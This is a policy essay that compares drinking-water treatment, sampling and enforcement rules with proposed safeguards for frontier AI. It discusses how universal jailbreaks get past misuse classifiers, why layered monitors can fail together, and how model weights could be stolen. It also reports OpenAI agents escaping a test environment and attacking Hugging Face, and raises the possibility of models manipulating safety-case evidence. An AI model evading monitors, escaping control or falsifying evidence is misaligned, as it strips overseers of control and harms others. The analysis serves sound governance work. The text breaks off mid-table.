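The American Water Works Association, a utility trade group, has challenged the rule, although in 2017 it had called for the complete removal of lead lines. NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026) notes that the Trump administration is defending the rule alongside environmental groups. The D.C. Circuit scheduled a hearing for 30 September 2026, and *American Water Works Association v. EPA (Lead and Copper Rule Improvements)* (Rolnick, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) still listed the case as active after the hearing.

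The main dispute is again about control. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued in support of the challenge that having access to a pipe is not the same as controlling it, and that a deadline is not feasible if the industry as a whole cannot meet it. EPA published guidance in August 2026 to help utilities find and replace their lead pipes. Critics quoted in *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections* (Willson, 2026) think the guidance dwells on obstacles and offers workarounds that could cause delays.

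### What makes required treatment reliable

The surface water rules have a better record than the lead rule. No outbreak from a US public water supply since 1993 has come near the size of Milwaukee's. That is only modest evidence, because outbreaks that large were also rare before 1993. But there are also good engineering reasons to expect the surface water rules to work better.

A utility's credit for parasite removal depends on tests of the equipment in a facility where removal is easy to measure, because measuring it at the tap is impossible. For ultraviolet light, testers must run water containing a known number of harmless microbes through a full-size reactor and count the survivors at different flows and lamp intensities. The utility earns the credit only while it operates the reactor within the tested range.

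The rules also combine filtration with disinfection, which usually fail for different reasons. Suppose each step is 2-log but stops working completely 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the plant averages about 3.4-log. If both steps always fail together, perhaps because they share a power supply, it averages only 2-log and lets through about 25 times as many parasites. The credits add up to 4-log in both cases.

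Short failures can account for most of the risk, which is why continuous monitoring is so important. A plant that achieves 4-log treatment for 99 percent of the year and 1-log for the other three or four days lets through about 11 times as many parasites as one that achieves 4-log all year. A monthly test would probably miss those days, but a turbidity meter that records every 15 minutes should catch them if the filters are at fault.

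Corrosion control for lead was weaker in all these respects. It was often the only barrier between a lead pipe and a glass of water, and its performance depended on the chemistry of each city's pipes. In Washington, D.C., the 90th-percentile lead level was 40 parts per billion in the first half of 2003, the second monitoring period in a row above the action level (EPA, 2004). EPA's *Appendix A IOCCT Designation Letter* (2004) reports 59 parts per billion for the first half of 2004. Nobody knew the cause at first, but investigators eventually traced the increase to a 2000 change of disinfectant from chlorine to chloramine, which produces fewer harmful by-products. Chlorine had kept the lead in the pipes in a mineral that hardly dissolves, and that mineral broke down after the change.

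As the first step in the remedy, EPA approved a field trial of orthophosphate, a corrosion inhibitor, in a part of the city that had the same pipe materials as the rest but was hydraulically separate, so any side effects would stay there. EPA also changed the national rule in 2007. According to EPA, a regulator has since had to approve any long-term change in treatment so that it can check for effects on corrosion.

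### Whether treatment rules freeze methods

One criticism of treatment rules is that they keep old methods in use. The regulator approves the methods that work at the time it writes the rule, and utilities have little reason to try anything else. For example, EPA concluded in 2010 that it could tighten the caps on acrylamide and epichlorohydrin, but its 2014 table still has the old values.

Prescribing a treatment method can lead to a dispute over whether the money could be better spent, as it did with Boston's water supply. The Massachusetts Water Resources Authority could not meet all the criteria for avoiding filtration, and the state told it to filter by June 1993. The state then deferred the requirement so the authority could rely on disinfection, covered storage and protection of the land around its reservoirs, according to Water & Wastes Digest (2022). EPA did not object at first.

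The federal government later sued to make the authority build a filtration plant. According to the opinion in *United States v. Massachusetts Water Resources Authority*, the authority preferred to use ozone, protect the watershed and replace old pipes faster. The trial judge found that the authority had violated the rule but refused to order filtration, and the First Circuit affirmed that decision in 2001. The authority kept its unfiltered supply and later added ultraviolet light. Boston was allowed a different method only after years of litigation and because a judge was willing to excuse a violation.

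Official routes to a new method also exist. Congress lets a state approve an alternative to filtration for a utility whose watershed is uninhabited, undeveloped and under consolidated ownership. The alternative must remove or kill more pathogens than filtration and chlorine together. This protects customers, but it holds a new method to a higher standard than the old one. EPA is more even-handed in its six-year reviews, where it looks for treatments that are cheaper or more effective and at least as protective.

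The 2006 rule is the best evidence against the criticism that treatment rules freeze methods. Scientists discovered in the late 1990s that modest doses of ultraviolet light disable *Cryptosporidium*, and within a decade EPA was giving treatment credit for it. EPA could do this because the rule requires a certain log reduction, and any equipment that passes the tests can count toward it. A treatment rule seems to freeze methods much less when it specifies performance rather than a device.

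### Whether treatment rules hide failures

A more serious criticism is that a utility can comply fully with the rule while its water remains dangerous, and nobody will notice because nobody is measuring the contaminant. Milwaukee's turbidity was within the federal limit while hundreds of thousands of people fell ill. Under the 1991 lead rule, a service line could count as replaced even if it was still in the ground.

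*Legionella*, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, is another example. EPA set no limit for it because the agency believed that treatment for *Giardia* and viruses would also control it. But according to the same EPA table, the bacterium multiplies in heating systems, which the water reaches after it leaves the plant. *Legionella* has since become the leading cause of disease outbreaks linked to drinking water in the United States. Treatment may work as intended at the plant and still not prevent the disease.

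Averages can also hide gaps in treatment. A utility using ultraviolet light may send up to 5 percent of each month's water through the reactor while it is operating outside its tested range. Most of that water would still get some light, but if it got none, a 3-log reactor would average only about 1.3-log over the month.

Legal limits can also hide failures. Compliance with the PFOA limit depends on the average of four quarterly results, so a brief surge between samples would not show up in the results. A turbidity meter reveals much more about a fault that lasts an afternoon than a quarterly laboratory test does, even though it does not detect the contaminant itself.

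The lead rule also required utilities to measure lead in people's homes as well as treat the water, which is how Washington discovered that its corrosion control had stopped working. This check depends on good sampling, which went badly wrong in Flint, Michigan. The parasite rules have no equivalent test at the tap, so the final check is whether people get sick. Health officials in Milwaukee learned of the outbreak in early April 1993 from reports of absent hospital staff, teachers and students, about a week after the turbidity had peaked.

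## Required safeguards in place of a measured AI limit

An AI regulator who cannot tell how dangerous a model is could require safeguards, as EPA required water treatment for *Cryptosporidium*. Developers would have to apply certain safeguards to any model that might be dangerous, even without proof that it is. Company frameworks and the EU's Code of Practice already work partly this way. But EPA's approach relies on treatments whose performance engineers can test, and the claim that AI safeguards could play the same role is an inference.

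### Safeguards tied to thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. All twelve include measures against misuse of a deployed model, and eleven include measures to secure the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Only nine set conditions for halting deployment if adequate safeguards are not ready, and eight set conditions for halting development.

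Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's other safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. The company has also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights took up two terabytes and a thief could send out only one megabyte a second unnoticed (both invented figures), copying them would take about 23 days.

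Misuse filters are separate AI models, called classifiers, that check users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic's filters are designed to block extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards consistently enough to extract a long chain of dangerous instructions.

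Developers can also stage access, for example by opening a model to vetted users first. Anthropic's policy exempts some trusted users from the filters. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that such programmes can change a model's biological risk, but that evaluations cover them less consistently.

Monitoring and incident response deal with whatever the filters miss. An October 2024 plan from Anthropic described slower classifiers that would re-examine conversations afterwards, and a procedure for retraining the filters whenever a new jailbreak appeared.

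The Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires safeguards against misuse to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". It gives filters and staged access as examples but does not specify how robust safeguards must be. Its security rules are closer to a treatment technique, because signatories must name the kinds of attacker they intend to stop and then adopt a list of measures, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives.

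### Applying safeguards without a finding

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having determined that the model needed them. Its policy at the time allowed release under the ordinary protections only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but had started preparing because it expected a later model might. Anthropic said it might relax the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

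In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards in place and continued to improve them.

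Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for automated research. Ruling out that a model had crossed it took more subjective judgement than the company liked, so it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In August 2026, OpenAI also could not rule out that Astra had crossed a threshold.

Before EPA requires a treatment technique, it must find that measurement is not feasible. Anthropic's experience would support a comparable finding for biological risk, because a regulator cannot enforce a limit on new models if the trial that measures the risk ends after their successors are out. But EPA must give reasons that a court can review, and its rule binds every utility, whereas Anthropic's decision bound only Anthropic, which could reverse it.

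Anthropic could also change what the protections had to achieve. In the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It argued that, at this level of capability, the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that a few employees capable of theft would hardly affect that danger. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic was changing its own requirements, whereas a water utility cannot decide for itself which parasites its filters must remove.

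If a regulator made the finding, it would also have to decide how strong the safeguards should be. In the earlier invented example with 50 attacks attempted a year, AI could at most double the average success rate. The strength required then depends on how much an unrestricted model would help:

| Factor by which the unrestricted model multiplies an attacker's chance of success | Largest share of attacks that may receive its help | Safeguards needed |
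|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 9 | About 1-log |
| 100 | 1 in 99 | About 2-log |
| 1,000 | 1 in 999 | About 3-log |

A regulator who knew only that risk had to be cut by a factor of between 10 and 1,000 could require safeguards that cut it 1,000-fold (3-log) and revise the requirement later. This resembles EPA's bins, which require more treatment for dirtier rivers, except that the regulator would choose the bin based on the worst plausible case. It would work only if someone could show that a given set of safeguards achieves a 3-log reduction.

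### What tests of misuse filters have measured

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the nearest AI equivalent to a validation test for a water filter, a trial of the type of filter that Anthropic later used for ASL-3. The researchers told outsiders how the system worked and offered them rewards for finding a universal jailbreak. Participants had to extract detailed answers to ten questions about weapons-related subjects. The researchers chose questions with harmless answers, much as testers of ultraviolet reactors use harmless microbes in place of parasites. An AI grader scored how much of the relevant detail each answer contained.

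The paper reports that the filters defended against universal jailbreaks through an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. That is roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Even if nobody succeeded in that time, the true rate could be as high as about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range). At that rate, a thousand people trying for ten hours each would find about six.

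The researchers achieved this robustness by setting the filters so strictly that they would have refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A company could hardly run a public service that refused so much. A more lenient setting would need its own test.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four versions of the system by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand attack queries. It also measures how often each version refused real users in its first week of deployment. The production version was the most robust and used the least compute, and the paper describes its refusal rate as acceptable.

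This scale is useful for ranking filters but cannot be converted into log removal, because it counts the flaws that testers found, and one flaw might let through a single attack or thousands. The table above counts whole plots rather than single tries, and a plotter can try many times. If a plotter makes 100 independent tries, a filter that provides 2-log removal per try provides only about 0.2-log per plot, because there is a 63 percent chance that at least one try succeeds.

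Evidence for other safeguards is often expert opinion. In the survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 70 to 91 percent of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. That is a reason to adopt the practice, but it doesn't tell a regulator how much risk reduction to credit it with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found safeguards for AI systems that escape their developers' control "vastly underdeveloped", with most companies describing research directions instead.

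### Whether barriers multiply

As with filtration and disinfection, two safeguards that each stop 99 percent of attempts give 4-log protection only if their failures are independent. If every attempt that passes the first also passes the second, the total is 2-log, and if a tenth of them do, it is 3-log.

Anthropic's 2024 plan had four layers: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring, and detection of jailbreaks after the event. The company intended each layer to catch misuse that got past the previous ones, but the plan contains no data on how often they would fail together. Some shared failures seem likely because the filters and the monitors are both language models looking for the same kinds of content. The plan also called for updating the filters with data from the monitors, which should improve the filters but could also make both layers miss the same misuse.

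The plan also suggested that a model that needs little computing power could scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a more capable model. The second model would not check anything the first had missed. If each caught 99 percent of the misuse it received, together they would catch only 98 percent, or about 1.7-log, which is worse than the 2-log either would achieve alone. A regulator who added the two 2-log credits would wrongly record 4-log. The arrangement is still sensible because it saves computing power and the second model can correct false alarms.

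An attacker may also bypass every filter. Suppose the filters and monitoring together stop all but one attacker in 10,000, a 4-log reduction, but one attacker in 200 can steal the weights. The overall reduction is then about 2.3-log, and improving the filters would barely change it.

Testers could measure the overlap by attacking the layers separately and then together. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the combined system achieves a 4-log reduction would take about 30,000 independent attempts without a success. Automated attacks could supply that many attempts, but many would probably be variations on one idea and so provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent ones.

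### Looking for an equivalent of turbidity

Turbidity works as a continuous check on a water filter because river water always contains particles. Attacks on an AI system don't arrive as steadily, so the number of requests a misuse filter blocks is hard to interpret. If that number falls, fewer people may be attempting misuse, or more of them may be succeeding.

A developer could supply its own attacks by sending known ones through the live system. If it sent 1,000 a day and the filter normally stopped 99 percent, about ten would pass, and that number would typically vary by about three by chance. If 30 passed one day, there would clearly be a fault, such as a bad software update. But the check would not test the filter against kinds of attack the developer had not thought of.

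Theft of the weights has a better surrogate: the amount of data leaving a secure system. This is a physical quantity that the developer can record continuously, and anyone copying the weights over the network adds to it. Anthropic already uses unusual traffic as a warning sign. However, outsiders see little of this kind of information. GovAI reports limited visibility into how companies monitor and respond to signs of biological risk, both before and after deployment.

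### Attackers who adapt

People trying to bypass an AI safeguard can study it and share what works, which parasites cannot do with a water filter. Anthropic expects people to discover new jailbreaks, and its policy does not guarantee results against "continually adaptive attackers". The credit a safeguard earns in testing may therefore stop being valid as soon as someone finds a new jailbreak.

Suppose a filter gives 4-log protection all year except for the three days it takes the developer to block a published universal jailbreak. If attacks are spread evenly over the year, the average protection is about 2.1-log. Starting with a 5-log filter would make almost no difference, but blocking the jailbreak within 12 hours would raise the average to about 2.8-log. The real average would probably be lower, because attackers who heard about the jailbreak would hurry to use it.

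A regulator that gave credit for AI safeguards would therefore have to count both how rarely failures occur and how quickly the developer detects and repairs them. The regulator should also suspend the credit after a new type of attack or a substantial change to the model, until the developer passes another test. EPA can leave a reactor's credit in place for years because the parasites it was designed for are unlikely to change much in that time.

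### Whether to require particular practices

Required safeguards are most justified where waiting for a measurement would mean waiting indefinitely. The Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that no one can yet fully assess from the available data. A missing filter could contribute to mass deaths, which is far worse than the annoyance an unnecessary one causes some legitimate users. Anthropic also says that its earlier commitments pushed it to develop better filters and that it implemented ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. Starting early gave it time to refine the protections before it was sure it needed them.

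That cost argument may fail for more dangerous models. According to a study by the research organisation RAND, cited by Anthropic, security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible". A rule that required such security would in effect ban those models. EPA avoids this problem because it can require treatment only to the extent feasible.

Critics can also point out that a list of required practices encourages companies to tick boxes and keep using methods that no longer work. There is some evidence for this in Anthropic's policy, which in 2024 dropped detailed instructions for evaluations, such as how much computing power to use for elicitation, because new research could make them outdated. The company now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid".

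Flexible wording has the opposite weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" even for major steps such as pausing development. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules, has little power over the definitions it enforces. Companies largely decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they need not disclose these as decisions. However, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

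EPA's rule for *Cryptosporidium* specifies performance rather than equipment, which avoids both problems. AI regulators can do the same only where a test exists. They could reasonably prescribe basic security measures that other industries already use, such as two-person authorisation. For misuse filters, they could require test results instead of a particular design. Safeguards against a model that sabotages its developer are not yet mature enough for either approach.

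### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write safety cases. The developer makes a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can find any that fail.

For a model that knows a lot about biology, the main claim might be that using it does not make novices significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporting claims would cover how well the filter performed in tests, how long it takes to block a new jailbreak, and how the model is protected against theft. The developer would also have to explain why it expected the safeguards to fail independently of one another. A checklist could record that every safeguard was present without requiring that explanation.

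Anthropic's 2024 policy drew on safety-case methods, and the current one recommends that developers make a "strong argument" about risk at each threshold. The Code similarly requires signatories to justify in a report why the risks are acceptable, and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must update the report if something materially undermines the justification, such as a serious incident.

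The weakness of a safety case is that its author usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when one caught fire in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. An official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Anthropic acknowledges that once AI models do much of the research behind a safety case, reviewers also have to consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence.

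Anthropic also concedes that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and would prefer third parties to judge which arguments are adequate. A regulator could make that easier by setting the minimum contents of a case. It might reject any case that lacked a recent test of the filters at the settings in use, a test of the layers together, or a maximum time for blocking a new jailbreak. Developers could still choose their own methods, but they could not substitute argument for the measurements.

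A water utility needs its regulator's approval before it makes a long-term change in treatment. Under the Code, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it does not have to send its report to the AI Office until the model goes on the market. If the Office agrees, the full version can follow up to 15 business days later. If the company's argument is weak, the public may therefore already be relying on it before the regulator has read it in full.

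## Sampling, verification and penalties

Water utilities, like AI developers, produce most of the evidence about whether they comply with the rules. But EPA decides in advance where and how often a utility must take samples, how a laboratory must test them, and how the results determine whether the utility complies. Without these requirements, a utility with too much arsenic in its water could test only on days when the level was low.

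### Who takes the samples

Utility staff or their contractors usually collect the water samples and send them to a certified laboratory, and the state receives the results. According to Weinmeyer, Norling and colleagues (2017), in *The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974*, 49 states run their own programmes. EPA oversees these states mainly by reading the violation reports they submit.

The sampling point depends on how the contaminant gets into the water. Arsenic comes from the source, so utilities test for it where treated water enters the pipe network, but they test for lead at customers' taps. They sample throughout the network for coliforms, a group of bacteria that can indicate contamination. The smallest systems need one coliform sample a month and the largest need 480. The California State Water Board's *Cost Estimating Methodology* (2020) describes the state's proposal that year to add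 its own requirements for sampling-site plans and for records of samplers' training.

The federal text reproduced by CustomsMobile allows no more than 30 hours between collecting a coliform sample and starting the test. If the water contains chlorine, the sample bottle must contain a chemical that neutralises it. Otherwise the chlorine would keep killing bacteria on the way to the laboratory, and the water would look cleaner than it was at the tap.

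### One bad quarter

As with PFOA, a utility that tests for arsenic every quarter must keep its running annual average within the limit, which is 10 micrograms per litre. These results are invented:

| Quarter | Arsenic (micrograms per litre) | Average of the latest four results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | | |
| 2 | 4 | | |
| 3 | 4 | | |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | Complies |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | Complies |
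| 6 | 8 | 11 | Violates |

The utility complies in the fourth quarter, even though the water contains more than twice the limit. It breaks the law six months later, when the water is below the limit, because two of the early low results have dropped out of the average and the fourth-quarter result of 24 has not. If that result had been 32, the average would have reached 11 and broken the limit immediately. A single result of 44 breaks the limit even if the other three are zero.

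Averaging samples makes sense for arsenic because the cancer risk depends on how much arsenic a person drinks over many years. Averaging would be dangerous for nitrate, which can make a baby seriously ill within days, so EPA judges nitrate on one sample and a second to confirm it. Catastrophic AI risks are more like nitrate, because a model that helps with one successful attack is unsafe even if it refuses all harmful requests for the rest of the year.

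### Public notice, enforcement and exceptions

A utility must notify the public within 24 hours if a violation could cause immediate harm, and has longer for less urgent ones. Since the 1996 amendments, utilities have also had to send customers information about violations. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) cite an earlier estimate that this requirement cut violations in Massachusetts by 30 to 44 percent. Their own study found more robust evidence for the basic duty to disclose than for the additional duties to mail reports directly or post them online. But these studies count recorded violations, and having to publicise violations also gives a utility more reason to avoid recording them.

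EPA can ask a court to order a utility to comply or to impose civil penalties, which depend on the seriousness of the violation and the number of people at risk. Residents can also sue unless the government is already prosecuting the case. But Weinmeyer and colleagues report that about nine in ten violations lead to no disciplinary or corrective action. One difficulty is that the people who drink a publicly owned utility's bad water may end up paying its fines.

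The Act also allows exemptions, which give a utility more time to comply, and variances, which let it exceed a limit. A utility may get a variance if its source water is unusually poor, and some small systems may get one if they cannot afford treatment that meets the limit. The state must attach conditions to protect health. AI companies' frameworks generally lack a comparable procedure, so a company that cannot meet its own standard may rewrite it. A public variance would leave the original standard in place and show which company had failed to meet it.

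### Violations that nobody records

*National trends in drinking water quality violations* (Allaire, Wu and Lall, 2018) covers 17,900 community water systems from 1982 to 2015. In an average year, about 8 percent had at least one health-based violation, meaning they exceeded a limit or failed to treat the water as required. In 2015 the figure was 9 percent, and those systems served nearly 21 million people. Violations were substantially more common in rural areas. They also jumped after new rules took effect, so a rising count doesn't necessarily mean the water is getting worse.

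The study excludes systems serving 500 people or fewer because their reporting is less reliable. It also excludes violations of testing and reporting requirements because only 9 to 23 percent of them reach the national database. EDGI's *Threats to Drinking Water Call for Stronger Regulation and Enforcement* reports that regulators record hundreds of thousands of these violations a year.

Some health-based violations are also missing from the national database, and federal auditors have looked for them by comparing it with states' own files. In *Beyond Violations*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Poli, Couleau and colleagues (2026) report that 26 to 38 percent of the health-based violations detected in the United States are never formally reported to the relevant authority. That would mean another 35 to 61 detected but unreported violations for every 100 in the official record.

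The design of the federal database makes gaps in testing hard to see. In 1995 EPA's inspector general described the database as "exception-based", meaning that states reported violations rather than every result. Its successor also lacks routine test results, according to Allaire and colleagues. A utility that never tested can therefore look the same as one whose water met every standard.

### Passing the test without cleaning the water

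Under the coliform rule of 1989, a system that took at least 40 samples a month broke the limit if more than 5 percent of them tested positive. A utility with three positives in 40 samples would have a rate of 7.5 percent. If it then took 20 more samples and all were clean, the rate would fall to 5 percent and the utility would comply.

*Sampling out* (Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead, 2009) looked for this behaviour in monthly data from more than 500 Massachusetts systems between 1993 and 2003. The systems that could most easily avoid a violation by taking extra samples were the most likely to take them. This kept a significant number of violations out of the record. Poli and colleagues add that the extra sampling was concentrated in months when a utility had already found contamination, which is hard to explain as general caution.

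Evidence from Brazil is more ambiguous. Poli and colleagues examined 5,565 municipalities from 2010 to 2022. Each year, between 5 and 17 percent submitted no data, and these tended to be poorer and smaller. About 45 percent of reporting municipalities took more samples than required, and they recorded fewer violations than those that took exactly the required number. The municipalities that oversampled may have been diluting bad results with extra samples, but they may also have had better water. Brazil also requires extra samples after any positive result, so some of the oversampling was compulsory.

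EPA has since removed much of the incentive to dilute. Its *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2013) abolished the monthly limit for coliforms. Since 2016, exceeding 5 percent has instead triggered a duty to inspect the system and fix any defects, and a utility breaks the rule if it fails to do so. The drawback is that customers hear less. The Journalist's Resource notes that utilities no longer have to tell residents about positive coliform results from routine sampling, as long as they fix the problem and signs of faecal contamination stay below set levels.

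Flint's lead sampling was flawed in several ways. The city switched to river water in April 2014 without corrosion control, and lead began to dissolve from its pipes. The lead rule required the city to test high-risk homes, but it could not show that it had chosen homes with lead service lines. Residents were told to run their taps the night before sampling, which flushes out some of the lead. In 2015 state officials had the city leave out two high results, one from a house with a water filter and one from a business. The 90th percentile of the remaining 69 samples was 11 parts per billion, below the action level of 15. Including the two results would have raised it above that level.

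A percentile is easy to manipulate when the result is close to the limit. In the earlier example of City A, 11 of 100 homes exceeded the action level. Leaving out two of those results would lower the share to 9 of 98, or 9.2 percent, and the city would no longer have to act. Adding 20 clean samples from low-risk homes would have the same effect. In 2015, Virginia Tech researchers contradicted Flint's official result when they tested more than 250 homes and found a 90th percentile of at least 25 parts per billion of lead.

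The scandal also seems to have changed reporting elsewhere. UMass Amherst's *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis* describes a study by Andarge, Ghanem, Keiser and Lade of lead results from 2011 to 2020. Before 2016, about 3 percent of medium-sized systems and 0.5 percent of small ones reported a level exactly at a federal threshold, which was unlikely to happen by chance. These clusters almost disappeared after news coverage of Flint began, a change that ordinary rounding would not explain. The researchers do not allege deliberate fraud.

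### Who tests AI models

AI developers run most evaluations of their own models. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release, and have found problems that developers then fixed. Non-profit groups such as METR also assess models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments use only public information and products. Assessors who get deeper access usually negotiate their own contract with the company, and outsiders rarely see the terms.

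Developers can also strongly influence when these assessments happen, what they cover and what the assessors publish. METR's redacted report on Anthropic is one example. A water utility with the same influence could choose which tap the state tested and on what day, and then redact part of the result.

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of whole companies, including their security, their decision-making and the models they use only internally. They define four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. At the second, which they say the most advanced developers should reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

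An audit can become outdated within days if the company changes the model. Under the proposal, auditors would therefore state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions change. To stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, the proposal recommends standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before auditors can take jobs with the companies they audit. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

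Some of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain from wider auditing. Still, the proposal addresses a weakness of audits, since the company being audited usually pays the auditor. Water utilities also pay their laboratories, but a laboratory that gets its known samples wrong can lose its certification. Without such samples, a supervisor of AI auditors would find it harder to tell a lenient auditor from a good one. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that audits need meaningful standards to check companies against.

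### Checking how companies use compute

An agreement to slow AI development might limit how much computing power a company uses to make its models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to check compliance in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and with what code or data. AI and human reviewers would then classify the jobs, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them.

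In their illustration, a company with no limit spends 66 percent of its compute on improving capabilities, and a company under an agreement spends 20 percent. They argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. This figure comes from an analysis of possible attacks, not from a trial at a real company. If it means 6 percent of the company's total compute, a company that reported 20 percent might be using 26 percent, nearly a third more than it reported. The error would still be small enough to distinguish that company from one using 66 percent.

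Dean and Larsen are especially worried that a company could cheat by using computers it left out of the log or by labelling capabilities work as something else. To catch mislabelling, each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 projects drawn at random from the work labelled as unrelated to capabilities, with bigger projects more likely to be drawn. The chance that all 30 draws missed the mislabelled work would be about 4 percent if it made up a tenth of the compute in that category, and about 55 percent if it made up a fiftieth. Reviewers would also have to recognise a mislabelled project, and Dean and Larsen concede that they cannot define capabilities work precisely.

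A developer might also split a large training run into smaller jobs to avoid regulation. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think cloud providers could probably detect this. Verification between parties that hardly trust each other, such as rival governments, would need more hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that taps the data centre's network. The verifier would repeat some computations in a secure environment and check the results against the record. The environment would release only a disclosure in a format both sides had agreed on.

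### What the law can punish

The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. California's SB 53 allows penalties against large developers of up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to follow their own published framework or to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

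For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, as much as 300 separate $1 million penalties in California. The chance of being caught and penalised matters as well as the size of the penalty. If California penalised only one violation in ten, the share of water violations that lead to any action, a $1 million penalty would cost an offender an average of $100,000 per violation, which it could easily treat as a business expense.

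These laws may also fail to cover some serious incidents. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, but a computer intrusion usually causes neither. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) notes that legal experts dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies to such incidents.

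California sued OpenAI in November under two older laws, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers a community or interferes with its use of property. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own policies.

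The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of every incident. The state had served a subpoena in late September and says it received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet tested these allegations, but if they are accurate, the state had to go to court for information that a water utility has to report routinely.

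A few days earlier, four non-profit groups had asked the same San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The groups argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The groups also say they have had to divert money and staff from other work. That claim matters because California lets private parties sue under its unfair-competition law only if they have lost money or property.

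California nonprofits want a court to bar more capable AI systems and stop AI from conducting research into them autonomously, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). If they won, the judge would need a way to decide whether a new model was more capable than the old one, and so would face the measurement problems that legislators have avoided.

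Litigation can influence a company before any ruling. Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked the court to bar new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. But companies that slow down together risk a lawsuit. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a case in which AI users accuse four developers of illegally restraining competition. A limit set by statute would reduce that risk, because the companies would not have to agree on it among themselves.

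### Which water remedies would carry over

The methods of gaming a water test have close equivalents in AI, although the matches are inferences:

| Abuse in water testing | AI equivalent | Remedy from water |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out high results | Reporting only favourable runs | A sampling plan fixed in advance |
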